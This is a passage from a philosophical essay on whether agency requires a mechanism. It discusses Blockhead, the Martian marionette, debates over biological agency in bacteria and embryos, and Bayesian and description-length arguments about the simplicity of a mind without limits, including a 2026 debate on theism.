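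*Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) defends a rival theory, *representationalism*. On this theory, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation, and psychologists can discover this relation by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. The woman is disposed to leave the party because she has a representation of when the bus leaves, and her disposition is an effect of her belief rather than the belief itself.

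Experiments show that beliefs have effects of their own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research by Gu and colleagues (2015) in which smokers' belief that they were getting nicotine affected their cravings more than nicotine did. A dispositionalist can accept this result, since whatever in the brain underlies the disposition may have caused the effect.

Schwitzgebel answers representationalists in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). One objection concerns *tacit belief*. Most people believe that the solar system has fewer than 20 planets, and also fewer than 21, 22 and so on. Nobody has stored all of these beliefs separately, but it is hard to say which one a person has stored. Another objection concerns beliefs that change gradually or are only partly present. Someone may sincerely say that men and women are equally intelligent, yet be surprised whenever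 a woman says something clever. A dispositionalist can describe exactly how far this person fits the pattern of believing in equality, but a representation seems to be either stored or not. Schwitzgebel also objects that it is unclear which representations are supposed to be involved in a particular inference or action.

A representationalist can say that people store a few beliefs and derive the rest, and that a stored belief can be stronger, weaker or harder to retrieve. These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory depend on details of human memory that we don't assume when we ordinarily talk about belief. If psychologists establish those details, they will have learned how humans believe things. To conclude that every believer must store representations, one would also have to show that nothing without them could count as a believer.

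The same disagreement divides theorists of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most defenders of the standard causal theory reject Dennett's test and ascribe beliefs and desires only to things with the right inner representations. This requirement may exclude some animals. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour just as well as a desire can.

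The pattern is also hard to describe without presupposing agency. Block points out that the movements of someone throwing a ball might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to shake off ants. If we describe the behaviour as throwing, we already assume a purpose. Dennett can accept this, because he claims only to say when it is correct to ascribe purposes, not to define them in purposeless terms.

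### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known counterexample to the pattern view is a machine from Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which philosophers now call Blockhead. It works as follows:

1. A very large team lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and so much time. For consistency, the team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
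2. A questioner types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The questioner answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine would answer sensibly whatever the questioner typed, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. But he also says that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent merely because they process information differently from us.

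Block's point applies to action as well as conversation. He argues that an intelligent being could have senses that, like a digital camera, distinguish only finitely many inputs. A table could then list a movement for every possible sequence of inputs in a lifetime. A robot with this table would cross a dark room and switch on a lamp, and would walk round a chair if someone put one in its way.

The table would be enormous. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so a conversation of 100 sentences could go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. Storing only one reply to each remark saves space, because only the questioner's choices then multiply. But if the questioner speaks *n* times, the last turn alone still needs (10¹⁵)ⁿ replies. That is 10⁹⁰ for six remarks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰), and 10⁷⁵⁰ for an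 hour with 50 remarks. Even if the questioner had only ten remarks to choose from at each of those 50 turns, the table would need 10⁵⁰ replies, roughly one for every atom in the Earth.

So nobody will ever build the full machine. Block replies that it only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to anyone who defines agency by behaviour, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that, in our world, behaviour this flexible is excellent evidence of an agent.

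Dennett suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids combinatorial explosion. Block answers that Dennett thereby concedes his point, since the new definition places a condition on what happens inside the system. Block also asks how strict the condition is. A smaller machine with some extra tricks might pass if it only has to put off the explosion for long enough, but if the explosion has to be avoided altogether, even human beings might fail. The concession is small, though, because Dennett can still say that any compact enough method will do.

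### Who did the thinking?

One explanation of the machine's stupidity is that its programmers did the thinking in advance. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His games are brilliant even if he is bad at chess.

If this were the whole explanation, the machine's history would be what matters. Block tests the idea by imagining an identical machine that came into existence by cosmic accident. It would have no programmers whose intelligence it could echo, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Those who agree with him about this case can't use the machine's history to explain why it lacks intelligence.

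Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. But the suitor and a poet may say the same words. Their behaviour then differs only if we count the source of the words as part of it, and nobody supplied the accidental machine's words.

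In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson explain that a thinker's later thoughts depend on earlier ones in a way that Blockhead's replies do not. What a woman learns on Monday changes how she would respond to all sorts of questions on Tuesday. Blockhead's replies for Tuesday were already in the table before Monday, and Monday's conversation only determines which part of the table the machine consults. On this explanation, a thinker's states have to shape one another over time, whether they are in neurons or in something else.

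One could also give up the intuition that Blockhead lacks intelligence, on the grounds that a table with 10⁷⁵⁰ entries is hard to picture and is nothing like a filing cabinet. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that the case resembles familiar ones, such as a person who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. But we normally discover that she doesn't understand when she gets stuck on a number that isn't in her table. Blockhead never gets stuck, so the familiar cases support the intuition less than they first seem to. The explanation in terms of dependence between thoughts is stronger, because it gives a reason to deny that Blockhead thinks even if it performs perfectly.

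### The Martian marionette

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke describes a body that looks human but has no brain, only a radio link to a computer on Mars. The body sends signals from its eyes and ears, and the computer sends back commands to its muscles. The computer works from a vast list of what a typical human being would do in each situation. The body would therefore behave like a person in any circumstances, but it seems to be a puppet rather than an agent.

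Peacocke's example combines two difficulties, because the computer uses a list and also controls the body remotely. Anyone who thinks that Blockhead has no mind will say the same of this computer, wherever it is. To see whether remote control matters in itself, suppose that living Martians choose each movement instead. The Martians are then doing the thinking. The man in Mele's example had his own intentions, which the Martians chose to carry out, but this body has none.

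The distance between a body and what controls it can't alone disqualify the body as an agent. In "Where Am I?" (1978), Dennett tells a story in which surgeons move his brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio. When that body walks across a room, he is walking across the room. The brain in the vat has his memories and wants what he wants, while the Martians controlling the marionette are only acting a part. If they got bored, the marionette might stop in the middle of a sentence, and its supposed beliefs and desires couldn't explain why.

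A defender of the pattern view can use this difference to argue that the agents are on Mars. The marionette's behaviour fits the human pattern only as long as the Martians keep to their policy. We could predict more by ascribing beliefs and desires to the Martians, including the desire to make the body look like a person. This argument is weaker if the Martians are so reliable that they would never stop, because the pattern in the body's behaviour would then be as stable as any human being's.

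One can require an agent's behaviour to depend mainly on what is inside it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use this requirement to distinguish two theories. They imagine a woman called Jane, who behaves normally but is controlled by distant puppeteers. Someone who looks only at behaviour might credit Jane with a mind like ours, but someone who also requires the causes of her behaviour to be mostly internal would not. Blockhead meets this requirement because its lookup table is inside it.

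The marionette case therefore shows that we need to know where the control lies before we can say which thing is the agent, but not that an agent needs parts. If an immaterial soul without parts moved the body instead, and the body's purposes were the soul's own, the soul would be the agent or part of it.

### From "no particular mechanism" to "no mechanism"

The pattern view implies that agency does not consist in having any particular mechanism. Many philosophers who reject the pattern view agree with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *functionalism* holds that a state is a thought or a desire because of its role in a system, not because of what it is made of. In a simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that produces a desire to be rid of it.

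Even if many different mechanisms can produce agency, agency may still need some mechanism, just as a bridge can be stone, steel or rope but must be made of something. Functionalism in this form requires an agent to have inner states that cause one another in an organised way. It leaves open whether those states must belong to different parts, which is what the defender of mechanisms and the believer in a partless soul disagreed about.

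The inference needs the further premise that an agent's dispositions could be basic, meaning that nothing inside the agent explains them. A glass is disposed to break because of how its molecules are bonded, but an electron is disposed to repel other electrons and, as far as physicists know, nothing inside it explains this. If being an agent is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways, and those dispositions could be basic, there could be an agent with no mechanism. Gilbert Ryle came close to allowing this in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he denied that having a disposition means being in a particular state. D. M. Armstrong disagreed, holding that every disposition needs an underlying state.

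Even if some dispositions are basic, an agent's would be very different from an electron's. One short formula describes how electrons repel each other. A ghost that could hold Block's conversation would need a suitable reply to each of 10⁷⁵⁰ possible series of remarks. If each of these dispositions were a separate basic fact, the ghost would be like Blockhead without the lookup table. Block thinks Blockhead is unintelligent because its processing is too simple, and this ghost would do no processing.

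The ghost's defender could instead say that one rule connects the dispositions, for example that the ghost always says what best serves its aims, given what it has heard. But then, like the shopkeeper doing her sum, the ghost must have aims and memories that together determine what it does. That would meet Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's demand that later thoughts depend on earlier ones. It would also mean that the ghost's agency no longer consists in its behaviour alone, and would reopen the dispute about whether such states need parts.

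## The view that organisms act in ways their parts do not explain

Every organism has working parts, but biologists disagree about whether those parts fully explain what it does. Some biologists and philosophers of biology hold that they don't, and that every organism, even a bacterium, is an agent. The philosopher Denis Walsh defended a view of this kind in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015).

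Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2022), in *Bridging the Explanatory Gaps*, define biological agency as the capacity of living systems to take part in their own development, maintenance and function by regulating themselves in response to the conditions they meet. They say agency in this sense implies neither intention nor consciousness. They think the concept can help explain what gene-focused research leaves out, such as how new traits originate.

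### One goal, many routes

The main argument for this view starts from the fact that organisms often reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a dung beetle that leaves a pile of dung to escape competition from other beetles. It gets away wherever it starts, and even if obstacles force it back towards the pile for a while. The argument then goes as follows:

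1. A description of the beetle's nerves and muscles explains the route it took.
2. If something had blocked that route, the beetle would have taken another.
3. What the possible routes have in common is that they all lead away from the pile.
4. So the goal explains something that the mechanism behind any one route does not.

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* applies this argument to a bacterium swimming towards glucose. Biologists know the mechanism well in *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium swims straight for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off again in a random direction. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration rises, receptors on its surface reduce the activity of CheY, a protein that makes it tumble, so it swims for longer before its next tumble.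 Enzymes then slowly alter the receptors until tumbling returns to its usual rate, and these alterations record the recent past.

Suppose that runs towards the glucose last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second. At 20 micrometres a second, the bacterium gains 30 micrometres on one and loses 20 on the other. It gets 10 micrometres closer every 2.5 seconds, although it never steers.

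Fulda accepts all this but thinks it leaves two things out. The bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire if this pathway had failed or the surroundings had been different. The mechanical account also treats it as incidental that the bacterium reaches food. On Walsh's account, which Fulda develops, the bacterium swims this way because it needs nourishment, the glucose offers it, and swimming this way is how to get it in these conditions.

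But the mechanism explains more than one route, because the bacterium responds to any rise in concentration and so would reach glucose placed somewhere else. It also explains which disturbances the bacterium can cope with. Uri Alon and colleagues (1999) varied the amounts of several proteins involved and found that tumbling still returned precisely to its usual rate, as a model of the network had predicted. Bacteria that can't make CheY hardly ever tumble, so they swim smoothly and fail to follow the gradient, although they need food as much as any others. Fulda can treat these mutants as exceptions, because he says only that the bacterium would do what its goal requires if other things are equal. But we have to know the mechanism to know which cases are exceptions.

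Fulda is more convincing about what different organisms have in common. A cheetah chases a gazelle, an amoeba hunts smaller cells, and a white blood cell pursues bacteria. Each turns left if its prey does. Describing the muscles and chemical signals separately would not show that all three are chasing something.

### Half an embryo

The biologist Hans Driesch concluded from such cases that no mechanism could be responsible. In 1891 he shook two-cell sea-urchin embryos until the cells separated. He expected each cell to produce half a larva, but many grew into whole, smaller larvae. Driesch reasoned that half a machine doesn't turn itself into a complete one, and he came to believe that a non-physical factor, which he called *entelechy*, guides development.

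Biologists have since found mechanisms that can do this. If one cuts away the belly side of an early frog embryo, the back half can grow into a small tadpole with normal proportions. Hidehiko Inomata and colleagues (2013) explained how the proportions stay normal. Cells on the back side release a protein called Chordin, which blocks the signals that make cells develop into belly. Cells on the belly side produce another protein, Sizzled, which protects Chordin from breaking down. A smaller embryo accumulates less Sizzled, so its Chordin breaks down sooner and spreads less far, and the pattern shrinks in proportion to the embryo. The proportions depend on how the cells affect one another, and the remaining cells can still interact after the cut. The mechanism does not need a separate part for each piece of what it builds, which Driesch had assumed a machine would need.

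Sultan does not share Driesch's conclusion. She regards the agency she has in mind as the physical outcome of natural processes, and told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that there is "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about it.

### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the concept of agency adds nothing to biology. They take its defenders to mean a capacity for goal-directed and self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection explains. In their view, mechanisms explain how organisms pursue goals, and natural selection explains why they have the goals they do. For example, if individuals that look for mates leave more offspring, and their offspring inherit the tendency, later generations will look for mates.

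They also argue that behaviour alone doesn't reveal an organism's goal. Animals reliably die, whatever their starting point and despite disturbances along the way, but death isn't their goal. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. Finding out whether the frenzy is adaptive requires counting offspring, not judging whether it seems good for the animal. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* takes the opposite view, that observing organisms' behaviour is enough to ascribe goals to them. The examples of death and *Antechinus* show that observers need another test, though it needn't be natural selection. One could also ask what the animal would do if circumstances changed, as with human purposes.

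In 1942 the anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat, born without forelegs, that had learned to hop on its hind legs. Its bones and muscles had developed in ways that suited hopping, although selection had never favoured hopping goats. This makes it harder to explain everything by selection. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* points out that if goals are what selection designed organisms for, a two-legged goat is simply defective, because goats are supposed to have four legs. DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that selection favoured bone and muscle that grow in response to strain. That is probably right, but then past selection explains the goat's body only when combined with an account of how that particular goat developed, and that account would still describe a mechanism.

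Sultan and colleagues believe that mechanisms can't fully explain how an organism's parts respond to their context, because the whole also regulates its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists need only include more of the context in the mechanism. The same stem cell can become different kinds of cell depending on signals from the tissue around it, so biologists study those signals too. In a nerve cell, the voltage across the membrane opens and closes channels, and charged particles passing through the channels change the voltage. The state of the whole cell therefore affects its parts, but experimenters can measure and alter every step. If "mechanism" covers such cases, as it does under Machamer and colleagues' definition, the influence of wholes on parts is not evidence against mechanisms.

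DiFrisco and Gawne also object that nobody can test whether an organism as a whole causes something, because nobody can change the whole without also changing a part. A defender of the view could reply that the cause is some property of the whole, such as its voltage. DiFrisco and Gawne accept such causes but count them as parts of the mechanism.

Finally, DiFrisco and Gawne find no evidence that thinking in terms of agency could advance experimental work. Someone who says that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing can't predict when healing will fail, or tell an experimenter what to alter. Biologists who study signals between cells can do both. DiFrisco and Gawne think the idea of agency sounds informative because words like "choosing" and "participating" come from human psychology, where they have a clear meaning. They accept psychological explanations of human beings,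 and possibly of other animals with complex brains, such as primates. They challenge their opponents to show concretely what the idea can do for research that existing explanations can't do better.

### The replies

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball says that many people who believe in biological agency think that mechanisms produce it. He compares agency to photosynthesis: one could describe how plants absorb light and transfer electrons without using the word "photosynthesis", but nobody concludes that photosynthesis isn't real. He also argues that natural selection gives organisms their goals without explaining how they pursue them, just as it produced eyes but doesn't explain how eyes work. Selection may lead us to expect that foxes chase hares, but we can't use it to predict whether a tired fox with cubs to look after will chase a particular hare.

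This is a good defence of the claim that agency is real, but making it means giving up the claim that mechanisms don't explain agency. DiFrisco and Gawne also don't claim that selection explains everything, since they leave the question of how behaviour works to the study of mechanisms. The comparison with photosynthesis assumes that agency is one kind of process, but they also dispute whether a bacterium and a fox have enough in common for that. Ball accepts that some writers on agency have claimed too much.

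No one has yet met the challenge about research either. Even according to the essay in Quanta Magazine, which is sympathetic to agency, there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could guide a research programme. In the same essay, the philosopher Samir Okasha says that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for organisms' ability to vary their responses, which biologists have always recognised. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) defend describing biological systems in terms of goals if the descriptions can be tested and help to discover new capabilities. This standard is reasonable, but a description can meet it even when there is a complete mechanism.

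### Organisms that maintain themselves

Another approach, developed by Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio in *Biological Autonomy* (2015), bases an organism's goals on how its parts are organised. A cell's membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the materials for the membrane. Each part helps maintain conditions that the others need. A flame or a hurricane also keeps itself going for a while, but it has no network of parts that produce one another. On this account, the organism's goal is to maintain this organisation, and agency is the work of the parts that manage its interactions with the environment. One such part is a bacterium's flagellum, the rotating filament that drives it towards food.

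An agent in this sense must have a mechanism. But someone who believes in spirits without parts need not accept this definition, just as they need not accept the definition of minimal agency that requires a metabolism.

Fulda objects that organisms have many goals they don't need to achieve to survive. An animal that fails to catch an insect usually lives to try again. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, try to connect particular goals with self-maintenance by treating actions as means to wider ends. The animal may not need to catch this insect, for example, but it must catch some to survive. Fulda also objects that if we explain an action only by the causes that keep the organism alive, we no longer explain it by what it was for.

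Fulda therefore proposes combining the two approaches. Biologists would first identify agents by how they behave, as Walsh does, and then look for the organisation that produces the behaviour. Fulda compares agency to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey and water are both viscous, although they are made of different molecules, and engineers can calculate how a fluid flows without mentioning molecules. Similarly, the definition of agency would not include any particular mechanism. Fulda insists that every agent would still have some mechanism, because he thinks agents must have a place in the physical world.

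The comparison also shows that a concept can be useful even when a mechanism explains what it describes. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell calculated from the motion of molecules that the viscosity of a gas should hardly depend on its density. The result surprised him, but his own experiments later confirmed it. Engineers still use the concept of viscosity.

### Useful explanations and missing mechanisms

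Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate whether something could have goals from whether it is useful to explain it by goals. For the first, they ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce if moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most bacteria and a whole beehive could, but a heart could not, because it has to be connected to the body in a particular way. Explanations by purpose can still be useful for things that have no goals of their own. For example, saying that the heart is for pumping blood is much shorter than giving a full account of muscles, valves and flowing liquid. Such explanations can also mislead. Biologists once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, and this hid how much the workers control her.

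Even the philosophers most committed to explanation by goals don't usually deny that mechanisms exist. Bourrat and Barron argue that Walsh showed only that explanations by goals are compatible with explanations by mechanisms, not that the former can't be reduced to the latter. In *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, a dissertation that Walsh supervised, Djedovic (2020) holds that biologists are entitled to talk of agents because it is useful, "even if mechanism is truly all-pervasive".

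Organisms can reach the same goal by many routes, which is a reason to explain them by their goals but not to think that they lack mechanisms. To show that they lack mechanisms, biologists would have to find an organism that kept adjusting its behaviour to its goals whatever they did to its parts. A bacterium does not meet this test, because it stops following glucose when it loses a single protein.

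## What an agent without a mechanism costs a theory

Biologists know of no organism that lacks a mechanism, so a theory that includes an agent without one adds something to what biology describes. If that addition makes the theory less likely to be true before we look at the evidence, the theory has to explain enough to make up for it.

An agent without a mechanism can count against a theory in three ways. It may be a new basic kind of thing. A short phrase such as "an invisible mind" may stand for something very complex. And if the agent could have wanted anything, it fits every outcome equally well and so explains none of them. These problems can occur separately. Martians with ordinary bodies who secretly built Stonehenge would not be a new basic kind of thing, but they could have had almost any purpose. An undiscovered force that obeyed one short equation would be a new basic kind of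 thing, but it would not be complicated or compatible with every outcome.

### New things and new kinds of thing

In 1846 astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing another planet, Neptune, which added one more thing of a kind they already believed in. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli explained the energy that seemed to go missing in some radioactive decays by proposing a new kind of particle, now called the neutrino. He called the idea a desperate remedy, and physicists did not detect the particle until 1956. The philosopher David Lewis held in *Counterfactuals* (1973) that positing new kinds of things counts against a theory, but positing more things of a kind we already accept does not.

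To a materialist, an agent without a mechanism is a new kind of thing. A dualist, who thinks that minds are basic and don't reduce to matter, may regard God or a ghost as one more mind. But if she is a dualist only about consciousness, she may think that people remember, calculate and plan with their brains. An agent that did all this without a brain or any other working parts would then be new to her too. There is no agreed way to measure how much positing a new kind of thing counts against a theory.

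### Freedom to fit any outcome

Suppose a man keeps 1,000 numbered tickets in a box, and one morning he finds ticket 417 on the floor. He thinks that either a ghost took it out or it fell out by accident. Before he considers which ticket it was, he puts the odds of a ghost at 1 to 100. Bayes' theorem tells him how to revise them:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the outcome if there is a ghost ÷ probability of the outcome if there is not).

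If the ghost was equally likely to want any of the tickets, the probability that it would take ticket 417 is 1/1,000. If an accident was equally likely to dislodge any ticket, the probability that it would dislodge 417 is also 1/1,000. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the odds remain 1 to 100.

Now suppose that an old family diary says the ghost will one day come for 417. A ghost with this purpose would take 417 with probability 1, which is 1,000 times the probability that an accident would. If the man can rule out relatives who have read the diary, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of a ghost.

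Without a diary, he might look at the ticket and decide that the ghost must have wanted 417. That assumption also makes the outcome certain, but it gives him no more reason to believe in a ghost. Only a thousandth of his original belief in a ghost was in one that wanted 417, so the odds of that ghost were 1 to 100,000. Multiplying by 1,000 brings them back to 1 to 100.

A vague purpose gives the ghost hypothesis some support. If the diary said only that the ghost likes prime numbers, and the ticket on the floor were 419, which is prime, the ghost would have had 168 tickets to choose from. The odds of a ghost would rise by a factor of 1,000/168, or about 6. A good ordinary explanation can make the ghost less likely. If ticket 417 were on top of the pile beside an open window, and an accident had a 1/2 chance of dislodging it, the odds of a ghost with unknown purposes would fall by a factor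 of 500.

The man can read the diary after he finds the ticket, as long as the purpose comes from somewhere other than the outcome it is meant to explain. *0 Defending the approach*, an essay by the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, points out that astronomers believe in dark matter because it explains gravity they had already measured, and that historians rarely predict their evidence in advance.

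Even an agent with a mechanism can fit any observation if we know nothing about its aims or limits. If the agent has no limits, we can use only its aims to infer what it would do.

### Complexity in a short phrase

*Description length* is a less misleading measure of an explanation's simplicity than word count. By word count, "a ghost did it" is simpler than almost any physical explanation, such as a physicist's pages-long account of lightning. Manokhin (2025), in *Why No Program Can Fully Measure Complexity*, explains that the complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the text and then stops. A regular pattern, like Dennett's row of black and white dots, has a short description. A million random letters take about 4.7 million bits, since the program has to contain the whole list. Andrey Kolmogorov formulated this measure in 1963,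 and Gregory Chaitin discovered it independently, according to *Is the Universe simple or complex?* in Plus magazine.

Ray Solomonoff used description length to assign probabilities to hypotheses before considering any evidence. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular program of *n* bits is 1/2ⁿ. If a hypothesis gets its prior probability in this way, each extra bit halves that probability, so 10 extra bits divide it by 1,024 and 20 divide it by about a million.

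Nobody can apply this exactly, because no program can always find the simplest description, as Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe and Everything* explains. A working program gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

Description length still helps explain why agents seem simpler than they are. In his essay *Occam's Razor* (2007), Yudkowsky compares the hypothesis that Thor causes lightning with Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Thor seems simple because people use their own brains to understand anger, but a program that behaved like an angry man would be far longer than one that solved Maxwell's equations.

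### A mind without limits

In August 2026 Adelstein debated the existence of God with the philosopher Richard Chappell. Adelstein said that the world contains minds, physical things and abstract objects, and that theism is only the hypothesis that one of these, mind, exists without limit. He argued that a designer with particular powers, desires and knowledge would be more complicated, because the hypothesis would have to specify them. He added that an unlimited mind would be perfectly rational and so would always want to do the right thing.

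One of two objections that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* (19 August 2026) was that hidden agents can explain anything. He imagined a society seriously debating whether aliens helped Napoleon. Their help would explain how an obscure Corsican became an emperor and beat larger armies. It would even explain his defeat, if the aliens had wanted him to succeed for only a few years. Alexander thinks explanations of this kind fit events better than true ones do, because true explanations leave loose ends. He therefore penalizes explanations that rely on hidden agents before considering how well they fit.

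Alexander's other objection was that taking away a mind's limits doesn't simplify it. A limit is something a mind can't do, so removing limits adds abilities. If removing limits made things simpler, he argued, a starship would be easier to build than a biplane. He guessed that Adelstein would answer that mind is basic and aircraft are not. So he distinguished consciousness, which he finds mysterious, from computation, which includes remembering and calculating. Designing a universe takes computation, and the effects of injuries and drugs show that people compute with their brains.

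A reader pointed out that a thing can be hard to build but easy to describe. "A sphere" is shorter than "a small sphere", although a gigantic sphere would take more work to make. In a second post, Alexander agreed that he had put the point badly and said we should compare schematics, not English phrases. "Aircraft without limits" is short, but the plans for a starship would be longer than those for a biplane. Nobody can type "mind without limits" into a computer and get a mind that answers questions. He illustrated this with rough file sizes for a worm's nervous system and for weaker and stronger AI models, showing that the sizes increase with ability.

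By then Adelstein had published a reply, *Why I'm Staying Out Of Responding To Scott Alexander's Piece*. He said that God explains about thirty features of the world, not one or two oddities, and that this doesn't require guessing at eccentric wishes, only assuming that a perfect being would prefer life to clouds of hydrogen. Alexander answered that the aliens also explain thirty things if you count each of Napoleon's victories separately.

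How strongly thirty features of the universe support God's existence depends on how they are related. If each is twice as likely with God as without, and they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2³⁰, or about a billion, but if the first guarantees the rest, they only double the odds. Alexander adds that people who discuss the universe must live in one that allows them to exist and reason, so it is no surprise that many of its features favour this. Adelstein's essay fairly answers that a man who survives because a hundred rifles jam has reason to suspect a plot to save him, even though he could not have observed anything else.

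The account of God's purposes is weaker. Alexander suggests that a perfect being might create nothing, to avoid causing suffering, or might create only pleasure. Like the ghost's preference for primes, a preference for life gives some support, but nobody can say how much without knowing how many other worlds a perfect being might have preferred.

Adelstein also argued that doubts about God's simplicity don't matter much. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some account of God as simple succeeds, and that if so, God has a prior probability of at least 1%. Multiplying these gives a prior of at least 1/10,000, which strong evidence could overcome. This amounts to claiming that God can be described in no more than about 13 bits.

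The multiplication is correct, but Alexander objects that one could defend almost anything this way. For example, physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with relativity. Someone could say that gremlins smooth over the differences, and that there is a 1% chance gremlins are perfectly simple. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10,000 incompatible hypotheses can each have a prior of 1/10,000. Adelstein therefore needs a reason to include an unlimited mind among them but not gremlins. His reason is that minds, unlike gremlins, are already among the basic things in the world.

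### Which language?

Alexander himself raises the best reply to his demand for a schematic, which is that description length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for creating a mind, a program could create one in a single line and set its limits to zero.

Description lengths in any two general-purpose languages provably differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. But if one language has a mind built in and the other doesn't, the translator has to include a complete program for a mind. The fixed number may then be in the millions, so this result doesn't settle whether minds are simple. To find out, we have to ask which things are basic in the actual world.

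Alexander answers that if the world contained a ready-made mind, brains would presumably use it, but they build up their abilities neuron by neuron. A comparison with electric charge strengthens this argument. Charge is basic, as far as physicists know, and nerve cells use it without making it out of anything. If reasoning were basic too, we might expect animals to use it in the same way.

A theist can say that only limited minds need brains, but then human beings are at most an example of basic consciousness, not of basic thinking. Alexander says an unlimited consciousness could think if it wanted to, but he sees no reason why it should want to. Adelstein admits that the step from an unlimited mind to one that knows everything and can do everything is the shakiest part of his case.

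Alexander's argument treats more capable things as more complicated, but they needn't be, as he partly concedes in a footnote. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game to its end and choosing the move that guaranteed the best result. Practical chess programs are longer because they have to take shortcuts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, proposed in 2000, similarly defines an ideal agent that learns about any computable environment by considering every program that might have produced its observations. The definition fits on one line, although no computer could carry it out.

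So an agent of enormous ability may have a short description. This helps Adelstein answer the claim that the most capable mind must be the most complicated. But the chess program isn't an example of an agent without a mechanism, because it works by storing positions and comparing results.

It is also doubtful whether program length can measure an omniscient mind. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no program can print every truth of arithmetic without also printing falsehoods. A mind that knew all those truths would have no description length, because no program could reproduce what it knows. A critic may treat the length as infinite and count that against the theory, while a theist may take it as a sign that program length is the wrong measure for God. We can't use the measure to settle their disagreement, because it only works if a program can generate the thing being measured.

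### Infinite power and large finite power

Swinburne had argued for God's simplicity long before this exchange. According to Langtry (2011), he thinks the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence depends on its simplicity and its scope (how much it claims), and that simplicity matters much more.

In *The Existence of God*, Swinburne argues that infinite power is simpler than a large finite power. If a being could lift up to 8,492,738 kilograms, we would want to know why it could lift exactly that much. If it can lift anything, there is no number to explain. He finds the same preference among scientists. Newton's theory let gravity act instantly over any distance, and Swinburne thinks this was simpler than giving it a very large finite speed.

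Description length partly supports him. It takes about 23 bits to specify one seven-digit number, so removing that limit multiplies the prior by roughly ten million. But this saves only the bits for the number, and lifting or knowing must still be described. Many limits also follow from the rest of a description and take no extra bits to state. A biplane's engine and wings already prevent it from reaching the Moon, so its plans don't need a line forbidding it. Likewise, a description of a forgetful man doesn't have to start with an unlimited memory and add a restriction.

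*The Argument from Arbitrary Limits for God Defended* argues that limits call for explanation in a special way. It defines a limit as a property that could have been greater in amount, such as a building's height of 1,000 metres. The atheist Sebastian Montesinos had objected that such arguments rest on an intuition that unlimited things make better theories. That intuition is a poor guide to what exists, though many physicists share something like it, since they wonder why the constants of nature have the values they do. Light and gravity, for example, travel at the same finite speed. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two neutron stars that collided about 130 million light years away, and gamma rays from the collision arrived less than two seconds later.

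Richard Dawkins argued in *The God Delusion* (2006) that a God who monitors and controls every particle in the universe can't be simple. Alvin Plantinga replied that, by Dawkins's own definition, a thing is complex if it has parts in an improbable arrangement, and God has no parts. Plantinga's reply is good if complexity is a matter of parts, but a theory can also be complex because it has to specify a great many abilities, and adding that nothing produces them doesn't make it shorter. Carrier similarly denies that theism is simple when measured by how much it specifies.

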